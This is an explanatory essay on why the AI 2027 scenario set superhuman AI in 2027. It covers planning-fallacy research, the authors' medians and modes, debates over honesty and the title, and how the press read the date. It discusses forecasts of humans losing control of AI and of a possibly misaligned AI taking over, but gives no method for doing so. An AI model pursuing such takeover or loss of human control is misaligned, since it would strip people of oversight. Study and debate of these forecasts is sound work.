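Each extra part shortens the story by six months. The last row is absurd, but it follows from the same rule. As with the old boiler, the most likely time for a single job to end is always right away. A more detailed story can therefore end earlier just because its author has cut the work into smaller pieces.

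### Harms on delays

Max Harms works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. In April 2025, he applied this kind of reasoning to the scenario in MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, which gives his personal views. He admired the scenario and agreed with most of it. In his own most likely timeline, humans lose control of AI mostly in 2028, which he thought was too close to the scenario's late 2027 to argue about.

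Harms described the project's method as repeatedly imagining the most plausible next step. He thought anyone who had renovated a building or run a software project would recognise this as a recipe for the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long one's own projects will take. His examples of surprises that such a plan leaves out were steep tariffs on AI chips, a major terrorist attack, a war over Taiwan, the exposure of an important chief executive as a criminal, and drastic regulation by Congress. He argued that other surprises, such as a hardware breakthrough, would speed AI up, but not by as much as some could slow it down.

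He called the scenario "unrealistically smooth", but recognised that this was hard to fix. Adding a few strange events would make the story as strange as real life tends to be, but each particular event would be unlikely. He thought humans would lose control around the end of 2027 in the most likely story and in about 2030 or 2031 in the median one. AGI forecasts on the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold had a similar gap at the time, with a peak around the end of 2027 and a median in 2031.

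Harms also went through the scenario month by month, saying what he expected instead. He thought it fairly likely that China would at least have blockaded Taiwan by August 2027. Partly because of the resulting shortages, he thought September was too early for Agent-4, the scenario's first AI to surpass all humans at AI research. He became less sure of this after the researcher Ryan Greenblatt pointed out that disrupted chip production would take time to slow AI down. In Harms's version, models of that level finish training at the end of 2027 or the beginning of 2028. His story is only a few months slower than the original, even with a blockade and a good deal of political chaos.

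So missing shocks probably don't explain most of the gap between 2027 and a median of 2030 or 2031. A more ordinary reason is Lifland's uncertainty about how long a task a superhuman coder must be able to complete and how fast AI would get there. A wrong guess about either could delay the date by years, even without a war or a scandal. Such errors also affect many stages at once, so the forecast resembles the correlated version of the five-stage project more than the independent one.

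### What the planning-fallacy experiments found

In 1979, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described the planning fallacy, in which people are confident that their own project will go to plan even when they know that most similar projects have run late. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, tested this in five studies of Canadian university students.

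The first study involved 37 students who were close to finishing an honours thesis. They predicted when they would hand it in, and the course coordinator recorded when they did. Later studies covered everyday tasks, such as writing an essay or fixing a bicycle, and a computer assignment that took about an hour and was due within one or two weeks. For most of these studies, the average number of days until the work was finished was as follows.

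| Task | Predicted | Actual | Finished by the predicted time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thesis, best guess | 33.9 | 55.5 | 30% |
| Thesis, if everything went as badly as possible | 48.6 | 55.5 | 49% |
| School work planned for the coming week | 5.8 | 10.7 | 37% |
| Other tasks planned for the coming week | 5.0 | 9.2 | 43% |
| Computer assignment, no prompting | 5.5 | 6.8 | 29% |
| Computer assignment, after recalling past assignments | 5.3 | 6.3 | 38% |
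| Computer assignment, after applying past experience to it | 7.0 | 7.0 | 60% |

Fewer than half of the students finished even by the date they gave for the worst case. Those who knew that someone would check their predictions were equally optimistic, so the students weren't just trying to impress the researchers. For the everyday tasks, they were 70–74% sure, on average, that they would finish in time.

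Buehler and colleagues asked 78 students to say their thoughts aloud while estimating when they would finish a school project. On average, 71% of a student's thoughts were about plans for doing the work and how it would probably go. Only 3% were about what might go wrong, and 7% were about past projects. The students were telling themselves a step-by-step story, much as Harms supposed.

Recalling past assignments before making a prediction made little difference. The bias toward predicting too early disappeared only when students had to work out when they would finish if they kept to their usual habits, and then describe how that could happen. But their predictions were no more accurate than anyone else's. They missed by 1.9 days on average, compared with 1.8 for students who had no prompting, because some now predicted too late. Moving a forecast later can therefore remove its bias without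 making it more accurate.

Imagining setbacks may not be enough to cure the problem. Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues (2000) tested this in five experiments in *People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios*. In the first, students wrote a best-case, worst-case or realistic story about how they would complete an assignment. Independent raters scored the stories for optimism from 1 to 10. The best-case stories averaged 8.5, the realistic ones 7.4 and the worst-case ones 2.7. The worst-case stories mentioned almost six problems on average, while the realistic ones mentioned about one for every two stories.

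After writing their stories, the students predicted when they would really finish. The kind of story they had written made no significant difference to their predictions. Across all three groups, they expected to finish 1.35 days before the deadline on average, but finished almost exactly on it.

In later experiments, researchers tried to give the pessimistic stories more weight. Some students wrote three different stories about the same assignment, but only the date in the first story helped explain their final prediction. Others wrote both a best and a worst case, and writing the worst case first didn't make them less optimistic. In a fourth experiment, students wrote about filing their tax returns. Those who wrote a plausible optimistic story expected to file earlier than those who wrote an implausible one, but plausibility made no difference for pessimistic stories.

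*Backward planning*, a later paper on how people predict completion times, reports that other studies have found the same bias in many kinds of personal, academic and work tasks. But a few of the results make it harder to apply the bias to AI forecasters.

The students were predicting their own work and mostly wanted to finish early, whereas AI 2027 predicts other people's work and was written by people who feared an early date. Buehler and colleagues asked outsiders to predict when someone else would finish the computer assignment. The outsiders were too pessimistic, predicting 8.5 days when the true average was 6.8, and they were about four times as likely as the students to mention possible problems. Newby-Clark and colleagues' outsiders also took pessimistic stories seriously. Those who read a pessimistic story about someone's tax return expected that person to file 6 days before the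 deadline, compared with 22 days for those who read an optimistic one.

Wishful thinking about one's own work therefore can't explain why the scenario came out fast. Concentrating on how things will get done may still affect outsiders' predictions. Outsiders who saw only a student's thoughts and plans predicted 8.0 days, compared with 8.8 for those who saw only the student's past completion times, but the difference was small and barely distinguishable from chance. Forecasters who rely on AI companies' own plans may also adopt some of the companies' optimism, since the staff do have a stake in the work and some control over it.

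Newby-Clark and colleagues cautioned that they had tested only tasks that one person did alone and that had a deadline, and they noted that the oil company Shell reportedly had success with a much more formal way of writing scenarios. A page from Colby College describes a study suggesting that people underestimate time less when they split a large task, such as homework, into several smaller ones. Cutting the five-stage project into more parts had the opposite effect. Listing steps may remind people of work they would otherwise forget. That could offset some of the underestimate that comes from giving each step its most likely length, but it wouldn't help with delays that nobody listed.

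### How the authors chose, and which criticisms survive

Harms's description is partly right, because the scenario was written one period at a time. But the year for AGI came from Kokotajlo's median, not from adding up the most likely length of each step, so the 30-month calculation doesn't explain the choice of 2027.

The word "mode" has added to the confusion. In October 2025, a commenter on *Checking in on AI-2027* wrote that the story was faster than the authors' mode. Lifland answered that it was faster than their median but close to most of their modes. Another commenter objected that the authors used "mode" to mean repeatedly picking the most likely next event, which would give a date earlier than the true most likely one. Lifland replied that he meant only the most likely year for a superhuman coder to arrive. He didn't think most other choices in the story had a well-defined mode,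 because it would depend on the categories used and on which earlier events the author took as given.

He described the method as a mixture of asking what felt most likely at each point, mostly without calculating it, and trying to keep the whole story plausible and avoid a degenerate one. He told AXRP that they tried to say what they thought most likely on the largest questions, such as whether the AI is misaligned and how far the government gets involved, and then filled in details they knew were individually unlikely. Vaguer statements would have been more likely to come true, but the authors wanted to give readers something specific to disagree with. Their separate forecast of how fast AI would improve after automating coding also helped them space out the milestones within 2027.

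Lifland also called the story the authors' best guess at the course of events given its dates for AGI. If so, some of the smoothness is justified, because a project that finishes early has probably had few long delays. In the five-stage project, if the stages are independent, the chance that at least one takes more than a year is normally 93%, but it falls to about 35% if the whole project takes exactly 30 months. A story in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027 should therefore have fewer delays to AI than a typical future would.

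But this defence covers only events that would delay AI. A terrorist attack or a scandal that didn't affect the pace of research would be about as likely in a world where AI arrives in 2027 as in any other. Harms's complaint about smoothness still applies to such events, and Lifland largely accepts it. He told AXRP that the team probably should have gone further in including extraordinary events, and that maybe they should have "sampled more crazy things happening". But he thought critics could then have attacked any particular event as far-fetched, probably with good reason, since it most likely wouldn't happen.

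The criticism also applies to anyone who treats the detailed sequence as a forecast. Five independent details, each with an even chance of being right, have about a 3% chance of all being right. The scenario has far more than five, and its authors gave one of the most important, the AI's goal, at most about a 20% chance. Harms had first named Jurkovic as possibly the only person connected with the project who expected events to move that fast, but in a reply under the LessWrong copy of *Thoughts on AI 2027*, Jurkovic said that he didn't, and that his median for AGI was in the second half of 2028. He made the more modest claim that the story's progression of AI abilities was close to his most likely timeline.

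Early results were slightly behind the scenario. *Checking in on AI-2027* compared the scenario's predictions for August 2025 with scores published by early October. The scenario predicted that AI agents would score 65% on OSWorld, a test of basic computer use, and 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs. At the end of September, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about 62% and 82%. *Checking in on AI-2027* estimated that the scenario was about a month too early. Some commenters thought the gap was larger, partly because the OSWorld score came from a revised version of the test and the SWE-bench score depended on letting the model make many attempts at once.

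A month's delay over about five months roughly matches the authors' later estimate that events were moving at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. But the predictions for 2025 mostly extended existing trends over a few months, which left little time for rare shocks or for errors to build up from one stage to the next. The 2027 section of the story depends most on one step following another.

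## Arguments for and against telling a story faster than the median

Even if every step in the story were plausible, its authors would still have to justify setting it in a year that all five thought was probably too early. In *Broad timelines* (March 2026), the philosopher Toby Ord urged people to plan for a wide range of possible dates. In the comments, a reader named Nick asked why the story wasn't called "AI 2031". He pointed out that Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031 when the story came out, and argued that they should have picked 2029 or 2030. He found it slightly disingenuous to choose the most likely year instead. Lifland replied, other readers joined in, and their discussion covered most of the arguments on both sides.

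### Every story needs a date

Lifland told AXRP that many people talked about AI taking over without working out what that would look like. A concrete story feels more real than an abstract argument and gives readers something to build on. But it needs dates, and even the most likely year has only a 29% chance in the earlier illustration, which is close to Kokotajlo's view in April 2025. Critics therefore can't object to 2027 just because it was probably wrong, since that was true of every year.

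This is a good defence of choosing a year, but it works equally well for 2029. Lifland told Nick he thought the most likely year was a fine choice as long as it fell between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles and the authors were open about it.

In the illustration, the 15th percentile is in January 2027 and the 85th is in April 2030, so Lifland's rule allows a range of more than three years. The scenario meets the rule under the forecast of Kokotajlo, who gave AGI about a 40% chance by the end of 2027, and more narrowly under that of Lifland, who gave it about 20%. It fails under FutureSearch's forecast, where the 10th percentile for a superhuman coder was 2027, because the scenario has one in March of that year.

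Lifland's rule also excludes the most likely date of a very unsure forecaster. On a lognormal curve, the peak falls before the 15th percentile once σ is above about 1.04. The rule also excludes the old boiler's most likely year, which is the first, because there is only a 10% chance that it breaks down by then. So the rule doesn't always allow choosing the most likely year, but it does when the forecaster is fairly confident, as Kokotajlo was.

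The benefit Lifland hoped for has been smaller than he expected. He told AXRP he was disappointed by how few good alternative scenarios others had written, given how much attention this one received. Some of the most useful criticism was of the forecasting models published alongside it, and those models didn't depend on the story's date.

### A plan without the delays

Another commenter under *Broad timelines* compared the scenario to a project plan. Someone might expect a project to take six months but write a step-by-step plan that takes four. The other two months are for delays, some of which nobody can name in advance. The six-month figure is better for scheduling other work around the project, but the four-month plan is easier for a colleague to follow and criticise because each step has a stated reason.

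Nick replied that if 2028 to 2031 already allowed for ordinary delays, then the authors really expected one of those years, and 2027 was the date if AI improved without obstacles. The comparison partly supports him, because the colleague in the example hears both numbers and knows what each is for, while someone who heard only "four months" would book the launch two months too early.

The comparison also fits the scenario badly, because the scenario's date began as a median and the later medians mostly reflected doubts about how hard the remaining work was. A manager can add two months to a four-month plan and keep its steps. But if a superhuman coder has to handle much longer tasks than Kokotajlo assumed, the whole story changes, including which company leads and how far behind China is.

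### An early warning

Nick thought prominent forecasters should lean towards later dates. Linch, another commenter, answered that someone could just as easily call it prudent to warn people about a serious danger that might come much sooner than they expect, even if the chance of that is less than 50%. Lifland said he had given this point some weight at the time, though he wasn't sure it had changed his mind about anything. He also said the team hadn't explicitly considered how well an early date would spread.

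The argument assumes that a chance well below 50% is worth preparing for, that an early arrival is worse than a late one, and that people are neglecting the possibility of an early one. Hardly anyone disputes the first assumption. Ord used Kokotajlo's forecast at the time to calculate a 28% chance that transformative AI would arrive during the current US presidential term, which ends in January 2029. He meant AI that could take over the world if misaligned, or could double the pace of technological progress. He got 35% for the next term, 13% for the one after that and 24% for all later ones. The next administration is more likely to face the problem, but a 28% chance is plenty of reason for this one to prepare.

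A commenter who put a 25% chance on AI research being fully automated within two and a half years gave several reasons to concentrate on AGI arriving early. Early arrival is riskier, and it is easier to plan for because less will have changed by then. Work aimed at early arrival also usually stays useful if AGI comes late, whereas work that assumes a late arrival is often little help if AGI comes early.

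Writers disagree more about whether preparation for early AGI is neglected. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, Tsvi argues that people trying to reduce existential risk already put too much effort into plans that help if AGI comes within ten years, and too little into plans that help if it takes longer. Ord also thinks that professionals in the field are hedging strongly against an early arrival. One of his readers disagreed, having seen almost no research on how to solve problems other than alignment if AGI came soon.

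Both sides could be right about different audiences. A legislator who has never considered AGI may learn a lot from a warning about 2027, while a researcher who already expects AGI by 2032 learns little from it. The scenario was written for a wide audience, which strengthens the case for an early date.

But the warning can also do harm. Ord thought a book he was considering had about a one-in-five chance of coming out too late to matter, which still left 80% of its value. In the earlier illustration, a project finished at the end of 2027 has a 57% chance of being in time. Someone who took the scenario's date as settled would put that chance near zero and might give up a project still worth doing.

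How early a warning should be depends on the costs of being wrong in each direction. Suppose people plan around whatever date the story gives. If AGI comes before that date, they lose preparation time, at a cost of *a* for each month. If it comes after, they have had a false alarm, at a cost of *b* for each month. Let F be the chance that AGI has arrived by the chosen date. Moving the date one month later then costs an extra *a* with probability F and saves *b* with probability 1 − F. The best date is the one at which these balance:

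a·F = b·(1 − F), so F = b/(a + b)

If a month of lost preparation is as bad as a month of false alarm, the best date is the median. If it is one and a half times as bad, the best date is the 40th percentile, about where 2027 fell in Kokotajlo's forecast. If it is four times as bad, which is not an extreme view for anyone who thinks AI might kill everyone, the best date is the 20th percentile, about where 2027 fell in Lifland's.

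However, the calculation assumes that people act on the date exactly as given. Once readers learn that forecasters move their dates earlier, they may correct for it, as a family learns to subtract ten minutes from a kitchen clock that is set fast. A government that already adds its own safety margin to experts' forecasts would prepare too early if the experts had added one first. Forecasters can avoid both problems by giving their real median and explaining separately why people should prepare for something earlier.

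### Whether the date was honest

In his charge of disingenuousness, Nick assumes that readers think the authors expect events to happen when the story says they will, and that the authors could have foreseen this. Lifland didn't dispute either assumption directly, but replied that the authors had been open about their forecasts.

The authors had, to a fair extent, disclosed that their forecasts were later than the scenario's dates. A footnote on the front page and the subtitle of Alexander's launch post on Astral Codex Ten both pointed to later dates. Kokotajlo also mentioned his later median in interviews, including his first about the scenario, with the journalist Kevin Roose. When a LessWrong user later asked whether the authors had honestly thought AGI was so close or had picked a date that would scare people, Kokotajlo said he had honestly thought so. That was a fair answer given his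 medians, but Lifland could not have said the same about himself.

The evidence is therefore against deliberate deception, but even sympathetic readers could miss the disclosure. Mowshowitz wrote in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* that Kokotajlo had moved his median from 2027 to 2028 because of events since publication, but Kokotajlo had moved it two months before publication.

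One critic of the scenario told Lifland that it had enough disclaimers and that more wouldn't have helped. He thought the problem was the form, because a story with exact months, footnotes and long technical supplements makes its authors look sure of themselves despite any disclaimers. Lifland didn't accept all of this, but he agreed that the team probably should have made its uncertainty about dates clearer or taken the time to move the story later. He added that they had expected far fewer readers, so they had spent more effort on attracting an audience than on considering what a very large one might misunderstand.

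Lifland told AXRP that he and his co-authors wrote two endings partly because they worried that a single ending would make them seem more confident than they were. But both endings follow the same events until late 2027, so they convey uncertainty about the outcome but not about the date.

Nick's own suggestion might have been more honest. In the illustration, 2028 is less likely than 2027 to be the right year, but a reader who mistakes 2028 for the authors' expectation ends up with roughly the right belief. For a story that represents Kokotajlo's view, though, this argument supports only 2028, his median. Justifying 2029 or 2030 requires the further claim that a story with five authors should reflect what all of them think.

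### What happens when the year passes

Nick also thought that a date between 2028 and 2030 would have kept the story relevant for longer without weakening its warning much, because AGI in 2030 would still sound very soon to most people. If 2027 passed without AGI, he expected many people to conclude that technology people are always wrong and to miss the point of the story. The critic who complained about the story's form feared that by 2028 people would take AI safety no more seriously than they took the 2012 apocalypse in 2013. Lifland called this "a very reasonable concern".

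Moving the story later reduces that risk but creates another, which is that AGI arrives before the story's year has even begun. The illustration gives the size of each:

| Year of the story | AGI arrives before that year | During it | After it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 14% | 29% | 57% |
| 2028 | 43% | 24% | 33% |
| 2029 | 67% | 15% | 18% |
| 2030 | 82% | 8% | 10% |

For someone with roughly Kokotajlo's beliefs, moving the story from 2027 to 2029 cuts the chance of a public miss from 57% to 18%, but raises the chance that the warning comes too late from 14% to 67%. Lifland's forecast implied about an 80% chance that 2027 would pass without AGI, and even 2030 would more likely than not have been too early. The credibility argument was therefore much stronger for him than for Kokotajlo.

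The blogger titotal, who wrote a long critique of the forecasting models, advised people to avoid actions that could backfire if they turned out to be badly wrong about AI. Lifland, posting as elifland, basically agreed where dates were concerned, saying that with some exceptions people shouldn't do things that would backfire if AGI took a long time. Publishing a story set in 2027 may be one of those things. It would backfire less if people who remember the story also remember that its authors gave later medians.

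### The year in the title

A story set in 2027 doesn't need "2027" in its title. The title is a separate choice, and it matters because people repeat it without the footnote, and many of them have never opened the story.

The best-known complaint came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, in the LessWrong discussion of his December 2025 post *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (Yudkowsky, 2025). He said that when he saw the title "AI 2027", he thought it was sacrificing credibility "come 2027" for short-term gains, at the expense of more cooperative people. He hadn't objected at the time because he didn't think objecting would make any difference.

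His complaint goes further than Nick's because it concerns harm to other people. The authors get most of the attention, but if 2027 passes uneventfully, everyone else who warns about AI will lose some of their reputation along with them, including people who never named a year.

Kokotajlo replied that the team would probably have chosen another title if Yudkowsky had complained. They had interviewed him for advice early on, while still calling the project "our scenario". Yudkowsky conceded that keeping quiet might have been a mistake.

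Kokotajlo first recalled having argued for "What Superintelligence Looks Like". Then he looked up the survey the team had used to choose a name. It showed his preferences in this order:

1. "What 2027 Looks Like"
2. "Crunchtime 2027"
3. "What Superintelligence Looks Like"

In hindsight, he thought only the third would have been better than "AI 2027". His first choice echoed "What 2026 Looks Like", the 2021 story he had promised to finish. He explained that a lot of discussion before the survey had persuaded him that the title should be short and include "27". He later used "What Superintelligence Looks Like" as an unofficial subtitle when he posted the scenario on LessWrong. But someone else who had seen the survey pointed out that it listed that title with the web address superintelligence2027.com, so the scenario would still have been presented with a date.

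Several people defended the title "AI 2027". One thought it summed up the story well and attracted more attention than any alternative would have. This commenter thought the title probably did more good than harm even if AGI comes later, provided that readers understood the dangers and found the events believable. Another said that "What Superintelligence Looks Like" would have been misleading in its own way, because only about seven paragraphs describe superintelligence and most of the rest is about how AI gets there and when.

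The claim about attention is hard to check. Lifland told AXRP that the response was around the 90th percentile of what he had expected, but the scenario also had Alexander's writing and Kokotajlo's reputation behind it, and nobody published the same story under another name for comparison. Lifland thought the title helped focus people on the date, more than the team had expected. He had mixed feelings about this, because many readers came to believe that AGI could arrive soon, which he considered a change in the right direction, but some fixed on 2027 exactly or were annoyed to find that it wasn't the authors' median.

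The computer scientist Boaz Barak thought the forecasts were too aggressive but told Kokotajlo not to worry much about the title. He thought people wouldn't hold it against the authors if AI had advanced so far by the end of 2027 that nobody still saw it as a normal technology, and that if it hadn't, calling the story "AI 2029" wouldn't have helped. The second claim is doubtful, because progress could look ordinary until the end of 2027 and then speed up, with AGI arriving in 2029. "AI 2029" would then have been right, while "AI 2027" would have been treated as a failed prediction during the two years when a warning was most needed.

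Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong and had some influence on how the scenario was produced, thought that people who believe AGI is close should say so loudly and publicly, so that others can treat the problem as urgent and the forecasters can "stand corrected" if they are wrong. That is a good reason to publish dates, but it fits less well with the defence that 2027 was only the most likely year, since a forecaster who gives an event a 40% chance isn't refuted when it fails to happen.

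Kokotajlo had more to gain from a hit than to lose from a miss, as long as people judged him by his probabilities. Suppose one forecaster gave AGI a 40% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and another gave it 10%. If it arrives by then, the evidence favours the first forecaster by 4 to 1. If it doesn't, the evidence favours the second by only 1.5 to 1, because the first had given that outcome a 60% chance and the second 90%. If people judge Kokotajlo by the title instead, a miss looks like plain failure.

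After publication, one reader proposed renaming the story "If AI was 2027". Kokotajlo shared the reader's worry but thought renaming it was a lot of trouble to go to just to repeat something the authors had said from the beginning, though he conceded that they might have to do it. Another reader suggested "AI 2027–2047" and added that even this would understate the uncertainty. In one version of the authors' forecasts, Kokotajlo's 80% range for superintelligence was 2027 to 2195, and Lifland's was 2028 to 2165.

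### Other fast stories

Two other well-known works set powerful AI at about the same time, and their authors handled the date differently.

Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, published *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years* in February 2025, two months before *AI 2027*. He opens by saying that the story isn't a prediction and that he doesn't expect progress to be so fast. He calls it his worst nightmare, drawn from the most devastating futures that he still finds plausible. His early date rests entirely on the case for an early warning, which doesn't require the date to be the most likely one. He is also hard to accuse of being disingenuous, because the disclaimer comes before the story and the title says "might". But he gives no percentile, so readers can't tell whether he thinks a takeover in two years has a 20% chance, which would satisfy Lifland's rule, or a 2% chance, which wouldn't.

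Leopold Aschenbrenner, who like Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI, published the essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He extended past trends in computing power and algorithms and concluded that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible", with superintelligence following by the end of the decade. He also distinguished the median from the mode. Because computing power and research effort were growing at a rate that couldn't last, he thought people could reasonably disagree about the median, but their most likely year should fall within the decade or so.

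Aschenbrenner's dates are close to what he argues for, so readers who take them as his expectation are roughly right. The objection about honesty therefore hardly applies to him. The objection about credibility applies in full, because he can't say that he was only describing one possible future. However, his subtitle, *The Decade Ahead*, allows for a wider range of dates than the title "AI 2027" does.

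Kokotajlo avoided the problem in 2021 by ending "What 2026 Looks Like" before AGI, but that left out the events he most wanted to warn people about.

Of these authors, only the *AI 2027* team both offered a prediction and dated it earlier than their medians. Clymer's opening suggests that they could have kept 2027 and still answered much of Nick's objection by adding a few sentences, though they might have lost some readers. The scenario would also have had less authority as a forecast, and predictive accuracy was one of their main aims.

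### What the November 2026 forecasts settle

In November 2026 the authors all came to expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed AI down. Their choice of 2027 should still be judged on the evidence available by April 2025, because a poor decision can turn out well.

A better test is to correct the mistakes in their reasoning without adding later news. Lifland's 2025 corrections to the two published models made their forecasts later, but he told titotal that the corrected models still gave about a 25–40% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027. He also thought that someone who was confident the trend in task length had no built-in acceleration, but accepted the rest of the model, should still put the chance above 10%. On these figures, 2027 was still a reasonable year for a story, although the case for it was weaker than the authors had believed.

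Anyone who judged the choice of 2027 by the latest forecast would have kept changing their mind, even though the choice itself stayed the same. It looked like a mistake in January 2026, when Kokotajlo's median for AGI was the end of 2030, but had come to look far-sighted by November.

The new forecasts weaken the argument that a later date would have kept the story relevant for longer. If the authors had followed Nick's advice and chosen 2029 or 2030, their story would now have superhuman AI researchers arriving years later than they themselves expected. Matching the median gives no lasting protection against becoming outdated either, because a detailed scenario can take more than a year to write, and these forecasters' medians have moved by more than a year in less time. In the AXRP interview, recorded before the November forecasts, Lifland said that the group's next scenario would probably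 have AGI arriving in roughly 2030 by default, which was Kokotajlo's median at the time.

The arguments about honesty don't depend on when AGI arrives. Any readers who thought in April 2025 that the authors expected AGI in 2027 misunderstood them, even if AGI does arrive that year.

Yudkowsky's prediction about credibility can't be tested until 2027 is over. Even on the November forecasts, the year could easily end without AGI. A Superhuman AI Researcher might exist inside a company for months before the public noticed any difference. The authors also want governments to slow AI down. If governments do so, partly because of warnings like this one, 2027 may pass without AGI, and many people will probably count that against the story.

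## How the press, officials and critics read the date

When Yudkowsky complained about the title in December 2025, journalists and sceptics were already describing 2027 as a prediction the authors had given up. None of the five authors had thought superhuman AI was more likely than not to arrive by 2027. They had said so from the start, but mostly where casual readers wouldn't look.

### What readers could see in April 2025

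The title and the dated chapter headings were the most noticeable parts. Anyone who shared the link also shared a one-line description, "A research-backed AI scenario forecast". At the top of the front page, Kokotajlo and colleagues predicted that superhuman AI would have an enormous impact "over the next decade", which allows for dates well after 2027. In the next sentence they called the scenario their "best guess" at what this might look like. They explained in a footnote to that sentence, the first on the page, that their medians were somewhat later than the story's dates and that the story was closer to their mode.

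The qualification was therefore attached to the right sentence, but readers had to open the note to see it, and had to know what a median and a mode were to understand it.

Kokotajlo posted a widely read copy of the first half of the story on LessWrong without the foreword, and so without the first footnote. He did write that the team was "highly uncertain", and he urged people to read the website instead. In a box before the copy's January 2027 chapter, Kokotajlo and colleagues describe AI going, during 2027, from mostly being able to do a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at everything, and they call this "roughly our median guess". They meant the pace of change once it had begun, but a reader could easily think they meant the year.

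The clearest disclosure of the launch was in Alexander's post on Astral Codex Ten. He asked whether the team thought things would move this fast and answered "Sort of no", then gave Kokotajlo's median and a rough range for everyone else's. He also hoped the scenario would make "our 3-5 year timeline" feel plausible, which means 2028 to 2030, counting from April 2025. However, this came after a long summary in which he used "we think" to introduce an intelligence explosion in 2027, and people who went straight to the scenario's website would not have seen it.

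In the technical supplement, which had the most numbers, Lifland and Jurkovic gave the three final medians for a superhuman coder in a table near the top. Lifland has edited that page several times since, but an early copy on the Alignment Forum, *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders*, has the same three dates, so they weren't a later correction. But they were in the table's last row, below the results of the two models, where three of the five medians were 2027. A reader who stopped at the first row would have concluded that 2027 was the median.

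The supplement also gave no medians for AGI, the milestone most people ask about. Kokotajlo had announced his AGI median in a short LessWrong post and repeated it in interviews.

It took only a few minutes to find out what the authors believed, but the team counted almost a million visitors to the website within weeks, and many more people must have heard about the scenario second-hand. Kokotajlo later said he hadn't expected the difference between median and mode to matter so much to people. One LessWrong commenter suggested this was because the authors saw the project as a story about what might happen, while the public mostly took it as a claim about when.

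### The curve that the authors publicised

The team also posted a graph on social media that showed the length of tasks AI could complete rising to the level of a superhuman coder in March 2027. In mid-2025, titotal went through the forecasting code and found that the curve didn't represent the model's typical behaviour. The authors agreed that it didn't closely match the typical run in which a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. They apologised and promised to fix it.

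The mistake mattered because people use such a curve to check whether reality is on schedule, and many different curves can lead to the same date. Suppose two runs of the trend model both start from 15-minute tasks in March 2025 and both produce a superhuman coder in March 2027. In each, every doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. (The model's other adjustments are left out here.) The runs differ in how long a task a superhuman coder must be able to do:

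| | Required task length | First doubling takes | Task length in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland's central guess | 10 years | 2.9 months | about 2 hours |
| Jurkovic's central guess | 1.5 months | 3.7 months | about 75 minutes |

In November 2025, a real AI model that could do 90-minute tasks would have been behind the first curve but ahead of the second, so someone who had seen only the first would have thought the forecast was failing.

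titotal's wider objection was to the shape of these curves. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time, then even infinitely many doublings take only 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months. The task length becomes infinite at the end of 2028, however short it was to begin with.

A Reddit user tested this by starting the simulation from tasks of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, but the median was 2035.

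Starting from 15 nanoseconds adds about 36 doublings. In runs where doublings keep getting shorter, these add only about eight months under Lifland's ten-year requirement. In runs where each doubling takes a steady 4.5 months, they add more than 13 years, before counting any help from AI itself. The first group of runs finishes early and produces the peak, while the second moves the median later than the peak.

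The model's most likely date hardly depended on how capable AI already was, so the model is weak support for choosing 2027. titotal knew that 2027 wasn't the median for any of the authors. He complained that they used impressive-looking graphs to make the year seem plausible, and the authors largely conceded this for this graph.

### The dispute of November 2025

In November 2025, a chart comparing a new AI model with the scenario's curve started an argument on X. Kokotajlo agreed that events were going somewhat slower than in the scenario. As the AI Futures Project later recorded, he added that the team's timelines had been "longer than 2027 when we published" and were now "a bit longer still". He wrote that he now told people "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though".

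He replied that his median had moved from 2027 to 2028 before the scenario came out, and from 2028 to 2030 afterwards. Many readers treated these two changes as one. The Marketing AI Institute, which writes about AI for business readers, reported that the project had originally predicted AGI could arrive in two years and that the authors' "new consensus" was 2030. But the authors had no such consensus, as Lifland's median that month was 2035.

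Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of neuroscience at New York University and a critic of AI forecasts, was among the sceptics who said they had been proved right. He had argued from the beginning that the events in the scenario wouldn't happen by 2027, and he regretted that the United States had built national policy around a flawed timeline.

Kokotajlo had become less confident in 2027, which gave the sceptics some support. But his change of mind couldn't show what would happen in 2027, which hadn't started yet. He also didn't share Marcus's view that the scenario was "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo", and he still thought AGI would probably arrive within about five years.

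The claim about national policy is harder to support. Vice President JD Vance read the scenario, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026), and reportedly later urged Pope Leo XIV to provide international leadership to avoid the outcomes the scenario describes. This suggests that he took the dangers seriously, but not that he expected them in 2027, let alone that the government planned around that year. An official could consider a 20% chance of those dangers enough reason to act.

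On 22 November Kokotajlo and colleagues added a paragraph to the foreword "to prevent misunderstandings". They wrote that they didn't know exactly when AGI would be built, that 2027 had been their most likely year at publication, and that their medians had been "somewhat longer". They linked the last two words to a tutorial on right-skewed histograms.

This was an improvement, because the qualification now appeared in the main text of the front page. But the authors put it in brackets towards the end of their answer to "What is this?", after an offer of prizes for alternative scenarios. They also gave no median dates, and used "somewhat longer" for both Kokotajlo's median, one year after the scenario's date, and Lifland's, four years after it. They now gave 2027 as the whole team's most likely year for AGI. But in April, in a note to the March 2027 chapter, they had given 2027 or 2028 as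 the most likely year for a superhuman coder, which comes before AGI.

The paragraph linked to the latest forecasts. A journalist who followed the link could find the new medians but not the old ones, and so still couldn't tell how much the authors' forecasts had changed.

### The articles of January 2026

At the end of December, the AI Futures Project published its new forecasting model, which put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old one did. Over the next few weeks, several newspapers and magazines presented this as a delay to the end of humanity.

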